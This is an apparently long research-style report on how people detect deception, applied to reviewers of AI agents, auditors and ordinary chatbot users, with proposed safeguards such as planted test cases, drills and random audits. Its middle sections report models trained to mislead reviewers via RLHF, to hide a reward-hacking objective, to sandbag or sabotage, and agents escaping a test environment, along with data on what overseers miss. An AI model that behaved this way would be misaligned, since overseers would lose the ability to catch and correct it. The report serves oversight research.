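On these averages, d′ is about 0.4 for the students and slightly below zero for the investigators. The investigators believed two-thirds of the false confessions, so they had a bias towards guilt rather than a general tendency to see lies. An overseer who looks for one kind of misconduct might similarly miss another. For example, a reviewer who expects a model to exaggerate its abilities could overlook one that hides them.

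The researchers used only ten recordings and recruited some of the investigators through personal contacts, so the results don't prove that detectives are generally worse than students. But the results also don't suggest that experience helps, since investigators with more years in the job were, if anything, less accurate (r = −0.26).

In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues told participants that half of the confessions were false. The investigators' bias disappeared, but their accuracy did not improve and their confidence did not fall. This fits the view that people's thresholds change with the setting while their ability stays the same.

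*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites Bond and DePaulo's review as finding that expertise does not significantly improve detection. It also mentions a study of interview transcripts in which experts did slightly better than untrained judges (59.4% versus 54.7%). The professionals who did much better, such as the police recruits Hartwig taught to hold back evidence, could question the suspect themselves.

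### When almost everything is harmless

Half of the confessions in Kassin's experiments were false. Most overseers will encounter deception far less often, and people miss a larger share of what they're looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the low prevalence effect in 2005 with a visual search task. When they reduced the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

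Professional training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport security officers. Both groups look for rare targets. In breast screening, radiologists find three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The baggage figure doesn't come from a controlled comparison of rare and common targets, so some of the misses may have other causes, such as well-hidden items.

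Having more time or a partner may not help much either. The same paper describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues forced people to respond more slowly or had two people search together. Neither change improved detection of rare targets.

People may miss rare targets because their searches nearly always come up empty, which leads them to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Their attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare targets.

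The two explanations predict different hit rates for people judging honesty. If a stricter threshold caused the whole drop that Wolfe and colleagues found, the same shift would reduce a hit rate of 47% to about 15%. If people instead paid no attention to about a quarter of the targets, the hit rate would fall only to about 35%. These figures are only illustrations, because finding an object in a picture is not much like judging whether a summary is honest. But either process could make a standing warning less effective. After months of harmless output, an overseer who still remembers that an AI system could be deceptive may catch far fewer deceptive messages than someone who received the same warning an hour ago.

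### Approving an AI agent's requests

People who supervise AI agents have to review many harmless requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had reached 97% by August 2026.

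A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous plan.

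To measure what reviewers miss, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. If they had refused requests at random, at the 3% rate of ordinary users, about 32 would have refused it. Some testers therefore noticed the danger, but the great majority approved the command. A misleading request that made a harmful command look routine would presumably have fooled even more of them.

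Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This looks like approval fatigue, though some of the decline could be because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results because it was promoting an automated checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would not harm them. A programmer whose own files were at risk might be more careful. Still, many real users choose to review less. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

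### Reviewers and persuasive wrong answers

Reviewers can also approve bad work after examining it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. A model could therefore earn approval for wrong answers that sounded right. The researchers trained small, now outdated models to answer questions about a text and to write programs. During training, an automated scorer stood in for human approval.

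They then paid people to judge the results, with more money for correct judgments. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the text it was about. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. The table shows how often they approved incorrect work.

| Task | Wrong work approved before RLHF | Wrong work approved after RLHF |
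|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a scorer built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a scorer built from general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so a reviewer guessing at random would have approved about half of the wrong ones. After the model was trained with RLHF, the readers approved more than half. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so their effort had not dropped. Even so, some faulty programs passed every test they thought of.

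In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training. The code cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the scorer did not see the text. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and training rewarded it for sounding right. In one of the three settings, Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults and switched to a newer model. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and it showed no sign of gaming the scorer. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of their design, because human evaluators often work that way.

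The criticism is convincing about the cause, and the 2024 figures are now poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they did not repeat the human part of the study, and their objections hardly affect its findings about reviewers. Whatever made the models so persuasive, reviewers paid for spotting errors approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. They would probably have done better with more time, because the texts ran to several thousand words, too long to read in three minutes.

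### Auditors who know there is something to find

Specialists who audit AI models can spend days on a single one. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes a 2025 auditing exercise at Anthropic involving four teams. Researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scorers used in RLHF. For example, it had learned that these scorers supposedly favoured recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to conceal this objective.

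Three of the teams found the objective. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer would. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts it with a successful team that had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. The researchers who trained the model had included invented documents describing the scorers' flaws, so a team that searched the data could find much of the answer written down. If a model acquired a goal by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

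The teams were also fully forewarned, since they knew that the model had a hidden objective and only had to work out what it was. The exercise included no model without a hidden objective, so it gives a hit rate but no false alarm rate. In ordinary oversight, somebody must first decide that a model deserves days of investigation.

Later exercises included innocent models. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' (2025) *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, specialists looking for models that deliberately underperformed on tests at first classified only one of five correctly and accused all three innocent ones. With more access, they classified two of the five correctly. Results were much better in Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' (2026) *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, where one researcher, working with an automated auditing agent, took less than two hours to identify all three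 models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and clear both innocent ones. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The difference probably has a lot to do with the saboteurs' lack of training in hiding what they did. Auditing can be easy without such training. In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of test models with hidden behaviours, many models readily revealed these behaviours when asked directly, until the researchers trained them not to.

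All of these exercises are too small to give a reliable catch rate. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that larger ones are hard to run because people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, and there are too few experts to form a large sample. Anthropic's automated agents can repeat the 2025 exercise as often as necessary. They solved it 13% of the time individually and 42% of the time when many agents combined their findings.

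Outside auditors may also have much less access than the successful teams in Anthropic's exercise did. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted it over six days in OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers had expertise and good reason to be suspicious, but they lacked the access that had mattered most in that exercise.

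Overseers with good access often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence.

### Overruling a lie detector

Software can also look for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. In tests on four language models, Goyal and colleagues found that some access to this activity made automated lie detection more accurate. An overseer who receives a warning from such software must then decide whether to believe it.

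Loconte and colleagues studied this decision with human lies. They showed each of 373 people ten short written statements about events such as a car accident. Half of the statements were false. Beside each statement was a verdict from what participants believed was an AI lie detector. The researchers had set the verdicts themselves, making them correct 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and had told each group its detector's accuracy rate. Participants gave their own verdicts on the same sliding scale as the detector, from certainly a lie to certainly true.

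The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Like d′ and unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the detector's threshold for calling a statement a lie.

The better detector had an AUC of 0.90, but people who used it reached only 0.76, which is equivalent to a fall in d′ from about 1.8 to 1.0. Unaided people usually have a d′ of 0.2, or an AUC of about 0.56, so the detector probably helped a great deal, although the experiment had no unaided group to confirm this. People would have done even better by copying the detector's answers. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an algorithm was 69% accurate on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people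 could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

Participants lost accuracy mostly by resisting the better detector's "lie" verdicts. They moved its verdict an average of 17 points towards "true" on a 100-point scale when it called a statement a lie, but only 3 points towards "lie" when it called a statement true. They also departed further from the detector when it was more confident. The scale may partly explain this, since a cautious person who stays near the middle will end up furthest from the most extreme verdicts, but it can't explain why people resisted "lie" verdicts so much more than "true" ones.

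Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and are reluctant to call someone a liar. Overconfidence probably contributed too. Even participants who knew that the detector was right 89% of the time rated their own performance slightly above the detector's on average, and the judgments of those who rated themselves higher differed more from the detector's results.

These participants were members of the public, not professional overseers. Setionago (2026) notes in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* that the task was hypothetical and offered no reward for accuracy. Overseers may be less reluctant to doubt an AI system than to call a person a liar, but experienced overseers could be just as overconfident as Kassin's investigators.

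The base rate of lies also matters. Half of the statements were lies, so most of the better detector's accusations were correct and participants were wrong to resist them. If only 5% had been lies, about 70% of the accusations from a detector that was 89% accurate on both lies and truths would have been false. When lies are that rare, overseers will often be right to dismiss such a detector's accusations, which will make it harder for them to recognise the correct ones.

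## Safeguards for users who are not on guard

Ordinary users have fewer tools than overseers and usually have no reason to suspect deception. A safeguard can protect them by making them suspicious at the right moment or by limiting the damage from falsehoods they never notice. Many common measures do neither very well because they rely on attention that unsuspecting users don't give.

### Disclaimers that are always on screen

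Commercial chatbots commonly display a warning that they can make mistakes. Because the warning accompanies every answer, it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. If 5% of answers are misleading, the warning appears beside 19 sound answers for every misleading one. A user who took it seriously every time would have to check every answer, and one who found nothing wrong the first dozen times would probably stop reading it.

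In Anthropic's coding study, professional testers were only about a third as likely to stop a dangerous command late in a session as early on, which is the clearest sign that repetition weakens warnings. Those testers had to respond to each request. A disclaimer that requires no response may lose its effect even faster, although the experiments on chatbot warnings are too short to measure this. The tag that Nahar and colleagues placed beside 18 answers still helped a little, but a regular user may see the same disclaimer thousands of times.

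Experiments also make warnings unusually hard to miss. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) displayed the warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds. They point out that real warnings are often subtle enough to go unnoticed.

A standing disclaimer may be more useful after somebody has discovered a falsehood, because it could help users accept a correction even if it never prompts them to look for one. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning that generative AI makes errors did not, by itself, reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written text. The warning did make a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the text's influence.

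### Warnings about a particular answer

A warning is more informative if it appears only beside doubtful answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are misleading, and a checking program flags 60% of those and 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 30 misleading answers and 95 sound ones, so 24% of the flagged answers are misleading, compared with 5% of all answers. A user who checks only flagged answers has 125 to check instead of 1,000. These rates are invented, but they show that even a mediocre program can make checking much more worthwhile.

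The program would still miss 20 misleading answers, and users might trust those more than before. Spearing and colleagues describe research on the "implied truth effect", in which labelling some misleading content leads people to assume that unlabelled content is accurate. But in other studies, warnings about AI-generated content lowered trust in both true and false information, so it is hard to predict how users would treat the unflagged answers.

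A warning is less reliable if it comes from the chatbot itself, because a chatbot that misled people to advance a goal could leave out the warning where they needed it. A separate program that checks the chatbot's claims against outside sources would be harder for the chatbot to influence.

### Labels that people believe but don't act on

Experiments with deepfake labels show how people can respond to a specific, correct warning. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments at the University of Bristol with 673 participants in total. In the first two, participants watched a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret, admit to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Each video had a real version with an actor and a deepfake version with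 the same script.

Some participants first read a general warning that deepfake videos exist. Others read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The table shows how many participants in the second and third experiments leaned towards thinking the person was guilty and referred to the video to explain why.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
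|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

When background noise hid the official's incriminating words, only 10.4% of participants judged him guilty based on the video. The specific warning therefore removed roughly half of the deepfake's influence in the bribery case. Disbelief in the warning only partly explains why it did not work better, because in each experiment 45% to 54% of the warned participants who said the video was a deepfake still relied on its content.

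The figures include people who answered only "maybe yes", and the second experiment had only 34 to 40 people in each group except the one with the noise. The fictional setting also makes the result hard to interpret. A viewer who knows that the official, the bribe and the deepfake are all invented may just be following the story, in which the official confesses. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out such explanations.

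Spearing and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with 1,250 people in each of two experiments. Participants read a briefing on a fictional hit-and-run, and most then saw a deepfake witness accuse a local politician. A specific warning again reduced the video's influence on judgments of guilt without eliminating it. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the supposed witness had fraud convictions. Even combined with the warning, this information reduced the video's influence by only about half. The researchers suggest that people dislike gaps in a story, so they keep using the accusation when they have no other suspect. If so, a label would work better with the correct information beside it. The setting was fictional here as well, but *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of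 politicians in which fact-checks similarly did not fully repair the damage to their reputations.

The Bristol results also show that careless labelling can do harm. The specific warning made people more likely to think the real bribery video was fake, and the share who relied on that video fell by 24 percentage points. The general warning weakened people's belief in the official's guilt whichever version of the video they saw, but made them no more likely to identify the deepfake as fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings about deepfakes altogether.

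### A button that checks the answer

A source check gives users evidence about an answer. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested one in a preregistered experiment with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared set, and the assistant gave a false answer. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

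Liao and Sundar varied how conversational an assistant was. People found false information more credible when it came from the more conversational version, even when the claim was absurd. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. A conversational style made this belief less likely to come to mind. In terms of truth-default theory, the style may have suppressed a possible trigger for suspicion.

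The experiment also compared four approaches to verification. One group had no means of checking, and another saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third group had to click a verification button before continuing. A fourth could choose whether to click one, and nearly half did. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

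People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful than those who didn't, so the check may not explain all of their lower trust. The compulsory button is a better test of the check because everyone had to use it, however doubtful they already were.

"Nearly half" is high compared with the 8.7% of Claude conversations in which Anthropic found users visibly checking facts. The button was right beside a health claim, which made checking easier than starting a search. Still, more than half of the participants didn't click it, even though the answer was always false and sometimes ridiculous. Each participant also asked only one question. Someone who had clicked 100 times and found 95 sound answers would probably click less often. Making the click compulsory avoids this problem in theory, but people can learn to click without reading the result, as they do with permission requests.

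Because the assistant never gave a correct answer, the experiment can't show whether checking made people better at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers also knew in advance which claims were false, while a commercial tool would have to identify them itself. If the tool found a real source that didn't support a claim and displayed that source as confirmation, the user would be worse off than with no tool.

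The most promising safeguard for unsuspecting users would check every answer automatically and interrupt only when it found a problem. They would not have to be suspicious or click anything to see the evidence, but they would still have to read the warning and act on it.

### Training and the cost of general doubt

Training could in principle teach people to look for problems without being prompted. But it helps them tell false items from true ones only if it raises doubt about the false ones more, and some training doesn't. Clark and Lewandowsky cite studies in which educational warnings about deepfakes failed to protect people from deception but made them distrust real videos or online news in general. Such distrust can also help dishonest people, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake and hope to be believed.

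More interactive training may work better. The University of Oulu's *AI chatbot shows promise in combating health misinformation* describes an experiment with Forty, a chatbot whose conversations are meant to prepare people to resist false health claims. Among 65 participants, Forty increased resilience to misinformation more than reading educational material or writing essays did. However, resilience alone is not enough to show that training works, because someone who rejected every health claim would also resist false ones.

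People can also mistake help from an AI system for training. Rani et al. (2025) followed 67 people who used an AI assistant to judge whether information was true. The assistant raised their accuracy by 21% while they used it, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15.3%. They may have come to rely on the assistant instead of their own judgment. This might not matter much for a user who always has a reliable assistant, but it matters a great deal if the assistant misleads them.

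When most answers are sound, users who become more doubtful of every answer will mostly reject more sound ones. If 5% of answers are misleading and a training course raises the chance of rejection by the same amount for sound and misleading answers, users will reject 19 additional sound answers for every additional misleading one.

A small experiment suggests how often doubt can lead people to reject correct answers. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, 15 young adults judged 30 answers about Alzheimer's disease from GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model. On average, they wrongly rejected 8.4 correct answers and wrongly accepted only 1.0 incorrect one. With web search results, they rejected 6.3 correct answers and accepted 1.5 incorrect ones, but took about twice as long. They accepted few incorrect answers largely because they rejected so many answers,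 including correct ones. With a newer model that made fewer mistakes, the same level of doubt would catch fewer errors and reject more correct answers.

Users who doubt a correct answer need not reject it, because they can open the source and confirm it in a minute. However, few people will do this for every answer all day. Users therefore need selective suspicion, which means doubting the answers that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if wrong.

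### What could trigger selective suspicion

An automatic check can prompt users to be suspicious when a reference doesn't exist, a quotation isn't in its source, or a separate system gives a different answer. These warnings depend on what the answer says, so they should appear more often beside false claims than true ones. The checks work best for claims that software can look up, though a second system that has processed the same documents might also detect a missing caveat.

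A chatbot could also prompt users to check its answers when the stakes are high. For example, it could give a recipe without a warning but ask the user to confirm a drug dose with a pharmacist. These prompts don't have to identify errors to be useful, because they direct users to check the answers where a missed error would do the most harm. They would lose this advantage if developers attached them to every answer about food, exercise or money to protect themselves from lawsuits.

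Telling people a system's motive is useful when it steers them with statements that are individually true. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labeling the content as AI-generated made no difference, but quoting the chatbot's instructions halved its influence. A shopping assistant could similarly name the seller paying for a recommendation when it makes one. But this may do little to change what people buy. In Salvi and colleagues' study, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made people much better at recognizing sponsored books but reduced purchases only slightly.

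Users can start to ignore any of these triggers if it appears too often. A designer who wants users to keep responding has to accept that some misleading answers will go unflagged.

### Defaults that don't require detection

Some safeguards protect people who never become suspicious. Suppose users catch 10% of misleading answers before acting on them, so 90% of the potential harm remains. A default that halves the harm from each missed answer would reduce this to 45%. Users would have to catch 55% of misleading answers in time to achieve the same result through detection alone, a far larger improvement than any of the warnings above seems likely to produce.

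A bank could delay a first payment to an unfamiliar account, which would give the target of a romance scam time to hear from a friend or relative. An AI agent could keep deleted files for a month, or be allowed to prepare an official form but not submit it. Users who discovered a deception late could then still cancel the payment or restore the files.

Developers could also make health assistants less conversational by default, since Liao and Sundar found that this made false claims less credible. It might make true claims less credible too, which their experiment couldn't test.

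Defaults limit actions better than they limit beliefs. A bank can return a payment, but nobody can easily reverse a change in someone's political views or give back the months a patient spent on a useless supplement.

### What EU law expects of users

The European Union's AI Act includes disclosure rules (Article 50), which depend on people noticing the information, and bans on some uses of AI (Article 5), which apply whether or not anyone notices. The dates below follow *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

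| Rule | What companies must do | Applies from | What it expects of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one | 2 August 2026 | To notice the information and adjust their trust |
| Article 50(2) | Mark synthetic output so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Little, if a platform reads the mark and displays a label |
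| Article 50(4) | Label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 | To notice the label and discount the content |
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Avoid harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 | Nothing for the ban to apply |

Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* gives a later date, 2 February 2027, for making watermark detectors work with one another. Article 50(3), which requires notice of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, has less to do with deception.

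The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that Article 50(1) is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and calibrate their trust. Companies needn't tell users they are dealing with an AI system if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This exception assumes an attentive user, but the Commission interprets it narrowly. DLA Piper (2026) explains that people's general awareness of chatbots isn't enough for the exception to apply, and that companies can't meet the duty with a notice buried in their terms and conditions or a vague reference to an "assistant".

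Article 50(1) should help most when people would otherwise mistake an AI for a person, as nearly all of the WhatsApp volunteers did. It does much less for someone who already knows they are using a chatbot. A bookselling chatbot could comply by identifying itself as an AI and still conceal which books it was promoting, although EU consumer law may separately forbid the concealment. The Commission also lists text auto-completion among the systems outside Article 50(1), so the duty may not cover a biased writing assistant like Naaman's.

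The rules for AI agents are more demanding. The European Commission's guidelines say that an agent should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for, and should identify itself again to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. Naming the person behind the agent could reveal a motive, and disclosure at the moment of decision is better suited to people who have started trusting the agent again. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the duty falls on the provider of the finished system, not explicitly on the developer of the underlying model. A scammer who builds an agent on someone else's model would probably count as the provider and is unlikely to comply.

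Article 50(4) relies more heavily on users, because a label protects them only if they discount what they see. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants often failed to do this even when they believed the label. The draft guidelines did at least base their test for a deepfake on the varied audience likely to see it, rather than on an attentive average person, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. Text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, so editors have to be vigilant instead of readers.

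Article 5(1)(a), as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Adding a label to comply with Article 50 doesn't make a prohibited practice lawful.

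The ban on manipulation doesn't depend on people being vigilant, so it suits unsuspecting users better than a disclosure rule does. But its scope is narrow. An invented reference is usually a mistake, not a purposeful technique, and steering someone towards one sponsored book is unlikely to count as significant harm. People who haven't noticed manipulation won't complain about it, so to enforce the ban, regulators would have to find it by testing systems themselves or obtaining companies' records.

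Amendments that took effect on 2 December 2026 take a more preventive approach to a different harm. They ban AI systems that foreseeably generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, such as training the system to refuse or filtering its output. A similar duty for deception would be harder to write, because a filter can recognise a forbidden image more easily than a misleading summary. But providers can test their own systems for hidden advertising and invented references, so a duty covering these would protect people who never think to check.

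## Safeguards for people who oversee AI systems

Employers can change what their overseers read, how often they encounter deception, and what evidence they see. To find out which change would help most, an employer has to use a laboratory detection rate to estimate how often its own overseers catch deception.

### From a laboratory rate to a catch rate

Suppose that warned reviewers in a study recognise 80% of deceptive outputs. At work, they read only 20% of outputs closely, and they become suspicious of a quarter of the deceptive ones they read. Adding the share read closely to the earlier suspicion formula gives:

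catch rate at the time = share read closely × probability of suspicion × hit rate once suspicious = 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.04

The reviewers therefore catch 4% of deceptive outputs during review. Suppose that outside evidence, such as a customer's complaint, later exposes 30% of deceptive outputs, whether or not a reviewer noticed them. Then 70% of the 96% that reviewers missed stay hidden, or about 67% of all deceptive outputs. The overall catch rate is about 33%, and nearly nine-tenths of the discoveries come after the review.

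All of these inputs are assumed, but the table shows how much each one matters.

| Change to the example | Caught at the time | Caught eventually |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 33% |
| Suspicious reviewers recognise every deceptive output | 5% | 34% |
| Reviewers read 40% of outputs closely | 8% | 36% |
| Reviewers suspect half of the deceptive outputs they read | 8% | 36% |
| Reviewers read 40% and suspect half | 16% | 41% |
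| Outside evidence exposes 60% | 4% | 62% |

Outside evidence has the largest effect on the total, while reading and suspicion matter most for stopping harm early. A perfect hit rate adds only one percentage point to the total, yet it is what most laboratory studies measure. An employer can use software logs to estimate the share of outputs that reviewers read, although reviewers may open a document without reading it closely. Few studies measure how often people become suspicious without a warning. The share that outside evidence exposes is even harder to measure, because doing so requires knowing about the deceptive outputs that nobody found.

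The laboratory hit rate also comes with a false alarm rate. If the reviewers in the study wrongly accused 20% of honest outputs, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.7. An employer who could tolerate only 2% false alarms would get a hit rate of about 36% from the same reviewers, and the share of deceptive outputs caught at the time would fall below 2%. But reviewers may suspect so few outputs because their threshold is already high. In that case, lowering both the suspicion rate and the hit rate would count the same reluctance twice.

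### Planted test cases

Airports use software called threat image projection to add fake threats to the X-ray images that security officers inspect. The software superimposes a stored image of a weapon or bomb on the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When an officer presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately reveals whether it planted the item. The officer then inspects the bag again without the fake, so that finding a planted item doesn't distract from a real one.

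Inserting fake threats into X-ray images of baggage makes threats less rare for airport security officers, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) write in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the fakes also give officers regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. An employer could similarly mix known deceptive outputs into an overseer's work and tell the overseer which ones they were before anyone acted on them.

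Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether the scores measure how well officers detect threats. They analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 officers at a European airport inspected over four years. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. This held only if officers missed more than a tenth of the images. The scores also predicted officers' performance in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

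That is encouraging, although an earlier study found a modest correlation with covert tests (0.31) in one dataset and none in another. Officers also knew that the software was monitoring them. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' research, officers judged about a third of the planted images to be unrealistic. If planted AI outputs looked artificial, overseers would learn to spot the planted outputs rather than deception.

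If an overseer reads 50 outputs a day and 3% are planted test cases, reaching 100 test cases takes about 67 working days. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that level would take about 170 cases, or more than five months of work, according to the standard formula for lengthening a test, which fitted their data well.

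Planting deceptive outputs may also help measure detection more than it improves it. The airport Buser and colleagues studied planted threats in only 2.9% of bags, so officers were still looking for something rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on such searches, links rarity to both fewer hits and fewer false alarms. If planting reverses this, overseers will catch more deceptive outputs but also doubt more honest ones. The airport's software recorded only whether officers found the planted items, so an employer copying it should also include outputs known to be honest and count how many of these overseers reject.

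### Unannounced drills

Airports use covert tests as drills. Officers know that the tests happen but not when, so the results are closer to an unwarned catch rate than laboratory scores are. In Buser and colleagues' data, 474 officers took nearly 1,200 covert tests in four years, or about 2.5 each, which is far too few to judge an individual but enough to judge a team.

Anthropic's coding study, in which 13.6% of testers refused a planted dangerous command, worked like a drill because the testers didn't know what the researchers were measuring. An employer could run the same kind of drill on its own staff. If staff caught the problem in ten of 100 drills, the true rate would probably be between 6% and 17%. That range is wide, but it would rule out the 80% that a laboratory study might suggest.

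Drills are most informative when reviewers also take an equally difficult test in which they are warned to look for deception. If a team recognises 80% of deceptive outputs when warned but only 10% in drills, more training in recognising deception is unlikely to help much. The employer should reduce the number of outputs each person reviews, or give reviewers a better reason to stop and look. If the team recognises only 15% even when warned, its members lack the skill or evidence to identify deception, and making them more vigilant will mostly produce false alarms.

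### Random audits and independent records

An audit of randomly chosen outputs doesn't depend on anyone being suspicious. Airports can similarly search a fixed share of bags by hand, a measure that Buser and colleagues say national rules can require.

Auditing 5% of outputs can raise the catch rate for individual outputs by at most five percentage points. It is much more effective against a system that misleads people repeatedly. If auditors recognise three-quarters of the deceptive outputs they examine, a 5% audit has an 85% chance of catching at least one of 50 deceptive outputs. The chance is lower if all 50 mislead in a way that auditors tend to miss.

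Random audits also provide an estimate of the total number of deceptive outputs, including those nobody caught, which court databases of invented citations lack. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs in three months, and auditors examine 500 at random and find 20 deceptive ones. The full set would then contain about 400. If ordinary reviewers correctly flagged 16 over the same period, their catch rate was about 4%. Allowing for sampling error, the total is between about 240 and 620, and the catch rate is between roughly 3% and 7%. Auditors miss some deception too, so the true catch rate is probably lower.

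Blair's judges became much more accurate when they had background facts. People who audit AI systems likewise need evidence that the system didn't write, such as payment records, test results or source documents.

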